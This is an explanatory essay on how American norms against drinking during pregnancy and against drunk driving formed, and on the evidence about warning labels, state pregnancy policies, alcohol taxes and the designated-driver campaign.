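Americans turned against drinking during pregnancy in about fifteen years, much faster than they turned against smoking. Doctors had tolerated it, but by the end of that period a waiter might refuse to serve a pregnant woman alcohol, and a prosecutor might charge her with child abuse for drinking. Yet about one in seven pregnant Americans still reports in surveys that she has had a drink in the past month.

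The evidence is also less clear-cut than it is for cigarettes. Heavy drinking can badly damage a fetus, but whether an occasional glass of wine does any harm remains disputed. Official advice rules out even the occasional glass as a precaution.

### From a limit to abstinence

Well into the 1970s, most people believed that a pregnant woman's drinking posed no risk to her or the fetus. *A Review of the History of Attitudes Toward Drinking in Pregnancy* (2015) traces this belief partly to the end of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, in 1933. After repeal, people rejected the older evidence about drinking mothers. Some researchers had also interpreted that evidence as a sign of bad heredity in drinking families, though alcohol was the more likely cause.

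In 1968 Paul Lemoine and his colleagues in France described a pattern of abnormalities in 127 children of alcoholic parents, but few doctors elsewhere noticed. In 1973 Kenneth Jones and David Smith, paediatricians at the University of Washington, described the same pattern and named it fetal alcohol syndrome. The children they saw were born to alcoholic mothers and had very low birth weights, visible defects along the midline of the face, and low IQs. O'Neil (2016) recounts in *Fetal Risk, Federal Response* that many doctors were sceptical at first. They asked whether malnutrition, cigarettes or illegal drugs might be to blame, and whether some level of drinking was safe.

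Animal experiments dealt with the first of these doubts. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Alcohol Syndrome* (1996), they showed that alcohol causes the syndrome in rats, mice and nonhuman primates, although not every fetus exposed to large amounts develops it. The experiments did not settle whether any level of exposure is safe. In humans, the most complete studies found between 0.5 and 3 cases per 1,000 births.

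The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism issued the first federal advisory on drinking during pregnancy in 1977. It described more than six drinks a day as an established risk, called the evidence on two to six drinks uncertain, and advised caution. A woman who had one glass of wine with dinner could reasonably conclude that the advisory didn't apply to her. In 1981 the Surgeon General advised women who were pregnant, or thinking of becoming pregnant, not to drink at all.

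Research had by then linked about two drinks a day to lower birth weight, but it hadn't established that one drink a week did any harm. The bigger change was that the 1981 advice no longer relied on evidence of danger, as the 1977 advisory had, and covered every amount that researchers had not found safe.

Government agencies had proposed warning labels within three years of the syndrome's naming, but Congress didn't require them until 1988. O'Neil argues that the law became possible only after warning labels on other products had become common, the public had turned against drunk driving and teenage drinking, and politicians had begun to treat the pregnant woman and her fetus as two people to protect. The alcohol industry eventually stopped resisting, partly because a brewer who was sued could point to the label and argue, as tobacco companies had, that customers knew the risk. Since 18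 November 1989, every container has carried a warning that women should not drink during pregnancy "because of the risk of birth defects".

The norm against drinking in pregnancy was easy to enforce in public because, as with second-hand smoke, the harm to someone else made strangers feel entitled to object. In one of the few incidents to reach the evening news, a bartender and a waitress were fired after refusing to serve alcohol to a pregnant customer. Hankin (2002), in *Fetal Alcohol Syndrome Prevention Research*, cites a count of only 36 network newscasts on alcohol and pregnancy between 1977 and 1996, about two a year.

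Unlike smoking, a pregnant woman's drinking doesn't bother the people around her. Those who object do so on behalf of the fetus, and they can only object when they see her drink. At home there may be nobody to object except a partner, who may be drinking too.

Understanding of fetal alcohol syndrome spread more slowly than the rule against drinking in pregnancy. Hankin reports that 62 per cent of American women aged 18 to 44 had heard of the syndrome in 1985 and 73 per cent in 1990. Only 39 per cent of those who had heard of it in 1990 correctly described it as a birth defect, so fewer than three in ten of all the women knew what it was.

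### What the warning label changed

Janet Hankin, a sociologist at Wayne State University in Detroit, and her colleagues ran the main studies of the warning label at a hospital's prenatal clinic. The patients were African American, lived in the inner city and mostly received welfare. About 80 per cent of the pregnancies were unplanned, and women first came to the clinic at 23 weeks on average, so they could see the label on a bottle long before they saw a doctor.

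At that first visit, interviewers asked each woman what she had drunk around the time of conception and in the previous two weeks. Most women cut down once they know they are pregnant, with or without a label, so the researchers could not simply attribute a drop between the two periods to the label. Instead, they estimated how much each woman would drink from her age, stage of pregnancy, number of previous pregnancies and earlier drinking. Her score was the difference between that estimate and what she reported. The researchers averaged the scores for each month and looked for a change after November 1989.

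Studies of the alcohol warning label found a small, delayed drop in drinking. *A Time-Series Analysis of the Impact of the Alcohol Warning Label* (Hankin, 1993), which covered more than 12,000 women, found that drinking began to fall in June 1990, seven months after the label law took effect. *FAS Prevention Strategies* (Hankin, 1994) separated light drinkers from women who drank at least half an ounce of pure alcohol a day, slightly less than one American standard drink. The light drinkers cut down by an average of 0.05 ounces of pure alcohol a week, the amount in one ounce of beer. The heavier drinkers did not change how much they drank.

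An average fall of one ounce a week could mean that every light drinker cut back slightly, or that one in twelve gave up a single 12-ounce can of beer a week. Either way, the women who responded to the label were those whose babies were in least danger.

The delay occurred because shops were still selling old stock. Seven months after the law took effect, Hankin's team found no warning on 14 per cent of beer containers, 66 per cent of wine and 70 per cent of spirits.

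The reason the heavier drinkers ignored the label is less certain. Seventy-one per cent of them had been pregnant before, and Hankin suggests that women who had drunk through an earlier pregnancy and believed their child was healthy felt safe doing so again. *Heeding the Alcoholic Beverage Warning Label During Pregnancy* followed up this idea with 17,456 women from one clinic. First-time mothers' reported drinking began to fall significantly in June, as the hypothesis would predict, since they had no apparently healthy child to make them doubt the warning. Alcohol dependence, which a label can't treat, is another plausible reason.

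Even the small effect among light drinkers didn't last. The longest version of the Detroit study, which covered 21,127 women between 1986 and 1995, found that drinking had risen again by 1992, even though awareness of the label at the clinic was still climbing and reached about 80 per cent that December. Awareness is also a poor measure, because 31 per cent of the women said in June 1989 that they had seen a warning label, five months before the law took effect.

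Because the law applied to the whole country on the same day, Hankin had no unlabelled group for comparison. Another event in mid-1990 could have caused the dip, or women may have changed what they told interviewers rather than what they drank. A national telephone survey of 365 pregnant women between 1989 and 1994 found no significant relation between seeing warnings and drinking, but a sample that small could easily miss an effect of this size.

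A much larger decline came before bottles carried warning labels. Mary Serdula and her colleagues found that the share of pregnant women who reported drinking fell from 32 per cent in 1985 to 20 per cent in 1988. Doctors' advice and the Surgeon General's warning may have contributed, but nobody has isolated their effects. Drinking did not fall among women under 25 or those with less education. As with Italy's smoking ban, many of the people most willing to change had probably done so before the law took effect.

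Since 2007, France has required every alcohol container to carry a small warning pictogram. Five years later, *Warning about drinking during pregnancy* surveyed 3,603 pregnant women and new mothers there. Two-thirds had noticed the pictogram, and nearly all of those understood that it meant abstinence. But 41 per cent of the women thought spirits were more harmful than wine or beer, and 9 per cent thought beer was recommended for breastfeeding mothers.

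It is also hard to show that personal advice works better. In Boston, 33 of 49 heavier drinkers in a counselling programme stopped or cut down substantially by the third trimester. In a later randomised trial at another Boston hospital, 123 women had a 45-minute session with a physician and 127 had only an assessment. Both groups cut down by about the same amount per drinking day. Perhaps the assessment questions were enough to prompt many women to drink less, or perhaps most would have cut down anyway.

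### How many women still drink

Most American figures come from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey that states run each year with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Interviewers ask women whether they are pregnant and how much they have drunk in the past 30 days. In July 2026 Emilie Bruzelius and colleagues published an analysis of 33,729 pregnant women from the survey. According to HealthDay (2026), the share who had drunk any alcohol in the past month rose from 9.1 per cent in 2011–12 to 15.2 per cent in 2021–22, then slipped to 14.5 per cent in 2023–24. Binge drinking and heavy drinking followed similar patterns.

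The CDC's estimates for 2021 to 2024 are close to these. Thomas, Gosdin and colleagues, in *Alcohol Consumption During Pregnancy Among Women Aged 18–49 Years*, found that 15.2 per cent of about 8,600 pregnant women had drunk alcohol in the past month, 4.9 per cent had binged (at least four drinks on one occasion) and 2.2 per cent had drunk heavily (at least eight drinks in a week).

The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period because Bruzelius's series starts at a low point. The same survey recorded 16.3 per cent in 1995 and 12.8 per cent in 1999, and *The Presence and Consequences of Abortion Aversion in Scientific Research* describes drinking in pregnancy as roughly steady since the 1990s. The survey also changed its sampling in 2011 to include mobile phones, so figures from before and after that year aren't strictly comparable. The increase since 2011 is statistically significant,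 but it may be a return to an earlier level.

The survey can err in either direction. It doesn't record how far along a woman is, so someone who learned last week that she was pregnant may report drinks from before she knew, or even before she conceived. Some of the one in seven are therefore not defying the norm. Other women may hide their drinking because they know others condemn it. In a typical state, fewer than half of the people selected respond, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

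Underreporting makes trends particularly hard to interpret. If disapproval weakened a little and more women admitted drinking, the survey would show a rise even if nobody drank more. Nobody knows how much of the increase since 2011 comes from more honest reporting.

The pregnant women who report drinking are a varied group. Thomas and colleagues found that 21.4 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 reported drinking, compared with 10.5 per cent of those aged 30 to 34. The rate was 18 per cent among college graduates and 12.9 per cent among women with no education beyond high school. Among women who had been in poor mental health for at least 14 of the past 30 days, it was 26 per cent, twice the rate among other women. These women were also about three times as likely to drink heavily, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. A graduate who believes one glass is harmless and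 a woman who drinks to cope with depression both break the rule, but more disapproval would probably do little to help the woman with depression.

People can also underestimate how common drinking in pregnancy is. Katherine Woodruff and Sarah Roberts interviewed state legislators about substance use in pregnancy and took the title of their article from a remark, "Alcohol during pregnancy? Nobody does that anymore". One remark doesn't show how widespread this belief is, but the mistake is easy to make when people who break a norm do it out of sight. College students made the opposite mistake about their peers and alcohol.

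### Laws aimed at pregnant women

In 1974, Massachusetts passed the first state policies on drinking in pregnancy. By 2013, 43 states had at least one. Roberts, Mericle and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Effects of Pregnancy-Specific Alcohol Policies on Drinking Among Pregnant Women*, divide these policies into supportive and punitive. Supportive policies include warning signs where alcohol is sold and priority for pregnant women in addiction treatment. Punitive policies include treating drinking as child abuse or neglect, reporting women to child protective services, and civil commitment, under which a state can confine a pregnant woman for treatment or to protect the fetus.

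In *Associations Between State-Level Policies Regarding Alcohol Use Among Pregnant Women*, Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues (2018) matched eight such policies to the birth certificates of 148 million babies born from 1972 to 2013. They used a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got a policy with the change in a similar group that did not. If one state introduces warning signs and another doesn't, births in the second suggest what would have happened in the first without the signs. They also adjusted for the mother's age, education and other characteristics, for poverty and cigarette sales in the state, and for each state's existing trend.

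Five of the eight state policies were each associated with higher odds of a low-birthweight baby (under 2,500 grams) or a preterm birth (before 37 weeks). None was associated with significantly lower odds of either. The table shows the changes in odds that Subbaraman and colleagues found, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant.

| Policy | Low birthweight | Preterm birth | Any prenatal care |
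|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | +7% | +5% | −18% |
| Drinking treated as child abuse or neglect | +6% | +9% | −13% |
| Limits on using medical tests in prosecutions | +8% | +11% | – |
| Priority treatment for pregnant women | +9% | +7% | – |
| Reporting for data or treatment | – | +6% | – |
| Reporting to child protective services | – | – | – |
| Civil commitment | – | – | – |
| Priority treatment for pregnant women and mothers | – | – | – |

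A sixth policy, civil commitment, was associated only with later prenatal care. Subbaraman and Roberts's *Costs associated with policies regarding alcohol use during pregnancy* (2019) extended the data to 2015 and found that four of the eight policies were still significantly associated with worse birth outcomes. It estimated that warning signs led to 7,375 extra low-birthweight babies in 2015, and that child abuse policies led to 12,372 extra preterm births. Roberts told Vox (2019) that researchers usually discuss the harms of substance use, but that this study also found "harms from the policies that we adopt in response".

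The proposed explanation is that fear keeps women away from prenatal care. In earlier interviews, women who used drugs during pregnancy said they had avoided care because a doctor might report them and they might lose their children. Some also feared learning that they had already done permanent damage. A woman who stays away misses both help with her drinking and routine checks for conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If this explanation is right, a warning sign could do harm even without threatening punishment, because telling a woman who drank last month that her baby may already be hurt could scare her away from care.

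The account is plausible, but the table only partly supports it. Reporting to child protective services should frighten women most directly, but it had no significant link to any outcome. Priority treatment and limits on prosecution should reassure women, yet they were linked to worse birth outcomes about as strongly as the child abuse policies were. Subbaraman and colleagues suggest that states may give pregnant women priority because treatment places are scarce. That may be true, but if a policy can reflect some other problem in a state, so could warning signs.

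The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Subbaraman and Roberts estimate that warning signs increased low birthweight by 0.3 percentage points across all births. If signs affect only the roughly 15 per cent of women who drink, the increase among them must be about 2 points, which is large for a warning sign given a usual rate of around 6 per cent for single births. The effect per woman would be smaller if signs also frightened women who drank before they knew they were pregnant.

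The economist Gulcin Cil came to the opposite conclusion about signs, finding that they were associated with less drinking and fewer very small and very premature babies. Cil used fewer states and years and looked at rarer outcomes, while Subbaraman and colleagues accounted for other policies in force at the same time. The disagreement matters because both studies compare states that chose their policies for their own reasons, and other differences between those states could have affected the results.

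Evidence from self-reported drinking is also inconclusive. *State Policies Targeting Alcohol Use during Pregnancy* (Roberts, Mericle and colleagues, 2019) analysed 57,194 pregnant women's answers to the national telephone survey and found that most policies were not associated with less drinking. However, an estimated 1.8 per cent of women binged where signs were required, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Women in states with child abuse policies reported less binge and heavy drinking, but women who could lose their children have good reason to underreport it. The researchers also couldn't rule out that states with worse drinking problems were more likely to pass laws.

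Some of the results look like noise. In the 2018 analysis by race, Black women were more likely to report drinking in states that gave priority treatment to pregnant women, and less likely to in states that gave it to pregnant women and mothers. The pattern was reversed for Hispanic women. It is hard to see why two such similar policies would have opposite effects, or why those effects would reverse between the two groups.

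Insurance records avoid the problem of self-reporting. *Association of Pregnancy-Specific Alcohol Policies With Infant Morbidities and Maltreatment* (Roberts, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) used claims for 1.4 million births and found that most policies did not reduce infant injuries linked to maltreatment or illnesses linked to alcohol. Some policies were associated with more injuries, but several results changed when the researchers counted the policies in force at birth instead of at conception. All the families had private insurance, so the data leave out many poor women, who may have the most to fear from child protective services.

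Together, the studies give little reason to think that laws aimed at pregnant women protect babies. Whether the laws harm babies is much less certain. The case that they do harm is stronger for child abuse policies, which give women an obvious reason to be afraid, than for the laws as a whole.

### Taxes and state liquor stores

Governments can also reduce drinking in pregnancy with policies that apply to everyone, such as alcohol taxes. A tax affects women before they conceive and in the weeks before they know they are pregnant, before a doctor could advise them about the pregnancy. It also doesn't give women a reason to avoid doctors. *Relationships between state-level general population alcohol policies and birth outcomes* (Subbaraman, Berglas and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which higher alcohol taxes were associated with fewer preterm and low-birthweight births and less child maltreatment.

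Their own study of 160 million births from 1972 to 2019 examined restrictions on sales. Mothers had 6 per cent lower odds of a low-birthweight baby and 3 per cent lower odds of a preterm birth where the state ran the only shops selling spirits. Stricter blood alcohol limits for drivers had no clear effect. Bans on selling spirits and stronger beer in grocery stores were associated with slightly worse birth outcomes, contrary to what the researchers expected.

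This evidence is somewhat better than the evidence for pregnancy-specific laws, because there is a simple reason to expect the effect. People buy less alcohol when it costs more or is harder to get, even if they ignore warnings. But the design has the same weaknesses. State monopolies changed little over the period, so the estimate for them depends on a few states, and the odd result for grocery stores suggests the method can produce effects of a few per cent where none exists. Taxes also make moderate drinkers pay for a problem they don't cause, which may be why legislators have found it easier to require warning signs.

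### The dispute over light drinking

Critics have long argued that abstinence advice went further than the evidence. *Fetal Error*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that researchers had found fetal alcohol syndrome in only a small fraction of heavy drinkers' children, and that no evidence showed a threat from moderate drinking. It also accused the government of exaggerating the number of cases, because state records showed far fewer than the official estimate implied.

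The complaint about numbers is less convincing now. Doctors often miss fetal alcohol syndrome or don't record it, so studies that examine children find more cases than studies that count medical records. In 2018 Philip May and his colleagues conservatively estimated that 1.1 to 5 per cent of first-grade pupils in four American communities had fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which include the full syndrome and milder conditions. The disorders are common at those rates, but this doesn't show that light drinking causes them.

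In a 2000 article, the sociologist Elizabeth Armstrong and Ernest Abel argued that concern about fetal alcohol syndrome had become a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of a threat. Armstrong's book *Conceiving Risk, Bearing Responsibility* (2003) argues that social anxieties shaped how doctors and the public understood the risk, and that Americans came to see a woman who drank in pregnancy as a sign of moral failure. Advice addressed to every woman also drew attention away from the much smaller group who drank heavily and needed treatment.

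Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on light drinking being safe, because a country can give reasonable advice and still respond badly to those who don't follow it. The history of state policies supports this part of the criticism, since legislators expanded punitive laws for decades without evidence that the laws helped babies.

Public health bodies say that no amount of alcohol is known to be safe in pregnancy. People can easily mistake this statement about what researchers know for a claim that every amount is dangerous. In 1996 an Institute of Medicine committee looked at data on low and moderate drinking and could not conclude whether the subtle problems reported in some studies amounted to a distinct condition. Later studies have linked even low levels of drinking to preterm birth and low birthweight. But researchers can't ethically assign pregnant women at random to drink, so every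 study compares women who chose to drink with women who didn't. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect their pregnancies, and more data of the same kind won't solve that problem.

Those groups differ in ways that could hide harm or create the appearance of it. College graduates are more likely than other women to drink during pregnancy, and their children tend to do well for other reasons. A study that didn't fully adjust for education could find no harm from light drinking even if alcohol had slightly lowered the children's scores. But women who drink are also more likely to smoke and to be in distress, and a study that didn't adjust for those factors could attribute their effects to alcohol.

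There are practical arguments for abstinence even if a small amount of alcohol is harmless. A limit works only if people can accurately count how much they drink. In one study of pregnant Native American and African American women in California, the heavier drinkers' estimated consumption was two to three times higher when the researcher measured the glasses they used instead of assuming standard drinks. Fetuses also seem to differ in how vulnerable they are to alcohol, and a doctor can't tell a woman in advance how vulnerable hers is. Finally, giving up alcohol for nine months is a small sacrifice for most women.

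Critics answer that the sacrifice isn't the only burden on women. A woman who drank at a party before she knew she was pregnant may spend months in fear, and some women who drink regularly may hide it from the one person who could help. These harms are real, but they come less from the advice itself than from its tone and from what happens to women who admit to drinking.

In 2016 Britain's chief medical officers advised pregnant women that the safest approach was not to drink at all. Earlier British guidance had advised women who chose to drink to keep to one or two units, once or twice a week, after the first three months. The officers added that the risk was likely to be low for a woman who had drunk only small amounts before she knew she was pregnant, and that she should talk to her doctor or midwife if she was worried. Their advice is stricter than the old limit and more candid than the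 American label, which doesn't indicate how worried a woman who has already had a drink should be.

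## Drink-driving and the designated driver

The best-known American campaign against drink-driving let people keep drinking as long as one person in each group stayed sober and drove the others home, whereas the campaigns against smoking and drinking in pregnancy told people to stop. Americans adopted the idea quickly, helped by some of the most popular television programmes. It is hard to establish how many lives the campaign saved, because it arrived in the middle of a long run of new laws.

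### Tolerance before 1980

American states began passing laws against drunk driving in the early 1900s but enforced them gently for most of the century. In Columbia News' *Professor Advocates for Tougher Laws Against Drunken Driving*, the historian Barron Lerner describes an "enormous tolerance" of drunk driving after Prohibition. Lerner says nobody called it good, but judges and police officers were lenient because they drove drunk too. According to The New York Review of Books, offenders expected a small fine or a short licence suspension, and even those with several convictions could usually avoid jail, partly because juries often ignored the law.

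In 1968 a federal report had already put drunk-driving deaths at roughly 25,000 a year. Yet a presidential task force on victims of crime left drunk driving out of its 1982 report, although 25,165 people died in such crashes that year, according to NCJRS's *Drunk Driving*, a US government training text. People still thought of the deaths as accidents for which no one was to blame.

Scandinavian countries had been stricter for decades. Norway had adopted a blood alcohol limit of 0.05 per cent (0.05 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood) by 1936, according to Gizmodo, which draws on Lerner's book. Many American states started at 0.15 per cent, nearly twice what they allow today.

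### Victims and new laws

In 1980 a drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter in California, and Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). NCJRS credits MADD and another group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, with first publicizing the people behind the statistics. One of the first victims to become known nationally was a five-month-old baby. By 1982 MADD had 100 chapters, and by 1983 legislatures had passed 129 new laws against drunk driving.

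The victims' stories changed whom people thought of when they heard about a crash. A juror who had once driven home drunk could easily imagine being the defendant, but after hearing a mother talk about her daughter, could also imagine being the parent. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving celebrates its 25th anniversary*, MADD's president describes the drunk driving of 1980 as "the last socially acceptable form of murder in America". That is an exaggeration, since few drunk drivers mean to kill anyone, but it conveys how MADD wanted people to see drunk driving.

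As with smoking, harm to other people seems to have changed more minds than harm to drunk drivers, although the drivers suffer most of the harm. In 2024, drunk drivers made up 61 per cent of the people killed in drink-driving crashes, according to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), the annual count by NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency. Their passengers made up another 12 per cent, and the remaining 27 per cent were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles.

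In July 1984 President Reagan signed a law that withheld some federal highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had set its minimum age at 21. A 2001 review led by Ruth Shults at the CDC found that when states raised the drinking age, crashes in the affected age groups typically fell by about 16 per cent. The law worked even though many 19-year-olds kept drinking, which helps explain why the Australian government compares its social media age limit to drinking-age laws.

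Australia put more effort into enforcement. From December 1982, police in New South Wales could stop any driver and demand a breath test, even if they had no reason to suspect drinking. They carried out about 1.3 million tests a year in a population of 3.2 million drivers, with the slogan "under .05 or under arrest". Road deaths fell by about 19 per cent. Science Serving Society, the website of the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, ranks this among the clearest and largest changes linked to any single road safety measure. At American sobriety checkpoints, by contrast, police might stop every third car but investigate further only if they notice signs of drinking.

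Random testing also gave people an excuse to refuse a drink. A man whose friends pressed another beer on him could blame the police, and nobody had to take his refusal as a comment on their own drinking.

### Writing the designated driver into television

By the mid-1980s American journalists had lost interest in drunk driving, and deaths had stopped falling. Jay Winsten, who ran the Center for Health Communication at Harvard's School of Public Health, had been working with the Boston television station WBZ. In 1986 the station backed a scheme in which waiters explained the idea of a designated driver to customers and gave free soft drinks to anyone who agreed to stay sober and drive. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* (1988), Winsten and others chose to use "positive peer pressure", promoting sober drivers as well as criticizing drunk ones.

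The custom was already common in Scandinavia. Apsler's *Transportation Alternatives for Drinkers*, a background paper for a Surgeon General's workshop, cites mid-1980s surveys estimating that 76 per cent of Norwegian drinking groups always appointed a sober driver, compared with 12 per cent of American groups. The response rate was only 58 per cent in the United States and is unknown for Norway, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Norway's low legal limit probably helped, because a driver there couldn't count on being under it after a couple of drinks.

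Americans liked the idea of designated drivers before television promoted it. In a 1987 Gallup poll, 91 per cent of people who went to social events with alcohol wanted their friends to use designated drivers, and 78 per cent of people who went to places serving alcohol said they would occasionally be the driver. The difficulty was deciding who would stay sober on a particular night, because everyone in a group may want a sober driver but hope that somebody else will volunteer. A norm of taking turns solves this problem, at least among friends who go out together regularly.

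Having a name for the role also made it easier to refuse a drink. Someone who ordered a soda in a bar might otherwise have looked prudish or unfriendly, but could now say "I'm driving" and be seen as doing the others a favour. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Driving home the message*, Carl McDonald, a retired Texas police officer, recalls that the people he arrested used to ask how else they were supposed to get home, with no taxis or buses nearby. The idea of a designated driver let him answer that one of the group could stay sober and drive.

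Winsten launched the national campaign in 1988. His staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood, meeting 250 writers, producers and other influential people individually to ask for a line or two of dialogue, which a writer could add without changing the plot. The Harvard Crimson's *Designated Driving Comes to Prime Time* (1988) reports that 13 studios agreed. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programmes took up the subject, including episodes of *Cheers*, *Dallas* and *L.A. Law*, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project*. The three big networks also gave the campaign advertising airtime worth more than $100 million a year by industry estimates. One slogan was "The Designated Driver Is the Life of the Party".

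Like an advertisement, a scene among friends in a bar can encourage viewers to choose a driver, and it can also show them that other people do this and expect it of one another. In Bicchieri's account, these two beliefs sustain a norm. But the campaign had unusual advantages. Nearly everyone already agreed that drunk driving was bad, and no industry stood to lose much, because brewers could still sell beer to passengers.

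### What people said and what breath tests found

In an April 1989 Gallup poll, two-thirds of American adults said they had adopted the practice of using a designated driver at social events with alcohol. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that 67 per cent of respondents in the same poll had seen at least one of the television messages, up from 54 per cent the previous autumn. A 1991 Roper poll found that 37 per cent of Americans, and 52 per cent of those under 30, had served as a designated driver. NHTSA cites a more recent survey in which 72 per cent of drivers had done so.

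Television doesn't account for all of this. In a 1987 survey in a Boston suburb, 53 per cent of 502 drivers who drank alcohol said that in the past year they had been in a group where someone stayed sober to drive. Only 3 per cent had been in a group that did so because a bar or restaurant encouraged it. Winsten told the Crimson that he wanted to "add momentum to changes that are already beginning to occur".

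Roadside surveys are better evidence than polls because they don't depend only on what people remember or admit. Researchers stopped drivers across the country on weekend nights and asked them to take a confidential breath test, which about 95 per cent did. Between 1986 and 1996 the share with any alcohol in their breath fell from 25.9 to 16.9 per cent, while the share who called themselves designated drivers rose from 5 to 24.7 per cent. Some of that rise may be a change of vocabulary, since a woman who had always driven her husband home from parties could start calling herself a designated driver in 1988 without doing anything differently. The breath tests don't depend on what drivers call themselves, and they show that fewer people were driving after drinking, but not why.

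### Why deaths fell

Alcohol-related road deaths in the United States fell by 25 per cent between 1988 and 1992, from 23,641 to 17,699, while other road deaths fell by only 5 per cent. This is a rough difference-in-differences comparison. Safer cars, seat belts and better emergency care should reduce deaths in both kinds of crash, so they can't explain most of the gap. But the comparison can't separate the effect of designated drivers from that of other measures against drink-driving in those years. The recession of 1990–91 may also have kept some people out of bars.

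The timing doesn't fit the television campaign very well. Deaths fell by only about 6 per cent in the campaign's first two years, then by 20 per cent between 1990 and 1992. They then stayed near 17,000 for several years while designated driving became more common. By 2007, 30 per cent of night-time drivers in the roadside survey said they were designated drivers. A norm might take a couple of years to spread and then stop reducing deaths further once the people willing to follow it were doing so, but that explanation would fit almost any pattern of deaths.

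The evidence for the laws is stronger because places adopted them at different times. Besides the effect of the drinking age, the review by Shults and colleagues found that a 0.08 per cent limit typically reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 7 per cent, and that checkpoints cut crashes by around 20 per cent. Norms probably contributed as well. Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston studied American high school seniors between 1984 and 1997 and found that drink-driving declined as disapproval of it grew. They suggested that the change in acceptability may have caused much of the decline, and attributed the growing disapproval to MADD, the higher drinking age and the designated driver campaign together. If they are right, the drinking-age law worked partly by changing the norm, so the effects of the two cannot be neatly separated.

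In 2024, 11,904 people died in crashes involving a driver whose blood alcohol was 0.08 per cent or higher, which was 30 per cent of all American road deaths. The older totals also include crashes with smaller amounts of alcohol, so the two series aren't directly comparable. On the current definition, deaths rose from 10,196 in 2019 to 13,599 in 2021 before falling. MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024* puts the 2024 total 17 per cent above the 2019 level. Americans are unlikely to have become a third more tolerant of drunk driving in two years. Deaths also depend on speed and seat belt use, so they are a poor measure of a norm over short periods.

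In 68 per cent of the remaining drink-driving deaths, at least one driver had drunk very heavily, with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 per cent or more. In its account, Harvard concedes that the gains came mostly among social drinkers and that problem drinkers hardly changed. Designated drivers also don't help people who drink alone.

### Trials and reviews of designated-driver programmes

Researchers have found little evidence that programmes promoting designated drivers reduce drink-driving. CDC's *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown* summarises a systematic review from 2005. Only one study of a mass media campaign, from Australia, was good enough to include. The share of people who said they always chose a designated driver rose by 13 per cent, but the number who reported driving drunk or riding with a drunk driver did not change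 significantly. In seven studies of bars that offered free drinks or food to designated drivers, the number of designated drivers typically rose by 0.9 per bar per night.

The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that the programmes fail. They also assessed only the promotion of designated drivers and didn't ask whether having a sober driver prevents drunk driving. CDC's *Mass Media Campaigns are Effective in Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports a more favourable review of media campaigns in general, provided that they are well made, reach enough people and run alongside other measures such as enforcement. Winsten's campaign arguably met those conditions, but it covered the whole country at once, so there was no control group.

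In *Experimental Testing of Designated Driver Cues*, Lange, Kelley Baker and Johnson (2000) report a randomised experiment on groups of young Americans heading to the bars of Tijuana, just across the Mexican border. They asked 65 groups who their designated driver would be and didn't ask the other 56. Breath tests on the way back showed no significant difference in drinking between the two conditions, among either drivers or passengers. But nearly 88 per cent of the groups that were asked named a driver without any discussion, so most had apparently decided already, which left little for a reminder to change. Some groups also switched drivers during the night, and the original designees who didn't drive home had drunk more than those who did.

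### Do passengers drink more?

The main objection to the designated driver is that having one gives everyone else permission to get drunk. Fear of a crash or an arrest helps limit how much people drink, and a sober driver removes that fear. Passengers who drink more may fall, fight or get alcohol poisoning, even if the drive home is safe.

On average, people seem to drink only slightly more when they have a designated driver. *Do companions of designated drivers drink excessively* compared people's estimated blood alcohol when they had a designated driver with their usual level when drinking away from home, using a telephone sample and a sample of bar customers. The average difference was 0.017 percentage points in both samples, or slightly less than one drink for an average man. But 15 per cent of the telephone sample and 30 per cent of the bar sample moved from below 0.10 per cent to 0.10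 or above, which is the kind of drinking the critics had in mind. Their levels rose by about 0.09 and 0.11 points respectively, or four or five extra drinks.

Any estimate of how designated drivers affect drinking should also include the drivers' own drinking. *The use of designated drivers by US college students* (DeJong and Winsten, 1999) surveyed a national sample of students. Among those who drank, 36 per cent had been a designated driver in the past month, and 40 per cent of these drivers said they usually binged but hadn't the last time they drove. Another 37 per cent had ridden with a designated driver, though the two groups could overlap, and 22 per cent of these passengers had binged when they usually didn't. For every 100 student drinkers, about 14 skipped a binge and 8 added one. These are self-reports, and Winsten had an obvious interest in the result, but the figures favour using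 designated drivers even before counting any crashes avoided.

A later economic study, *Do Designated Drivers and Workplace Policies Effect Alcohol Consumption?* (2012), found that people who probably used designated drivers drank more. However, it measured their use of drivers indirectly, and people may arrange a driver because they already plan to drink heavily.

Some designated drivers don't stay sober. In 1996 about a third of self-described designated drivers had drunk something, although 95 per cent were under 0.08 per cent. By 2007, 84 per cent had no alcohol in their breath, which suggests that people were taking the role more seriously. Results were worse in a college town's bar district, where *Breath alcohol concentrations of designated drivers* (2013) tested 165 designated drivers and found that about 40 per cent had been drinking. Some groups give the keys to whoever seems least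 drunk, and a norm that permits drinking under certain conditions is easier to bend in this way than a flat prohibition.

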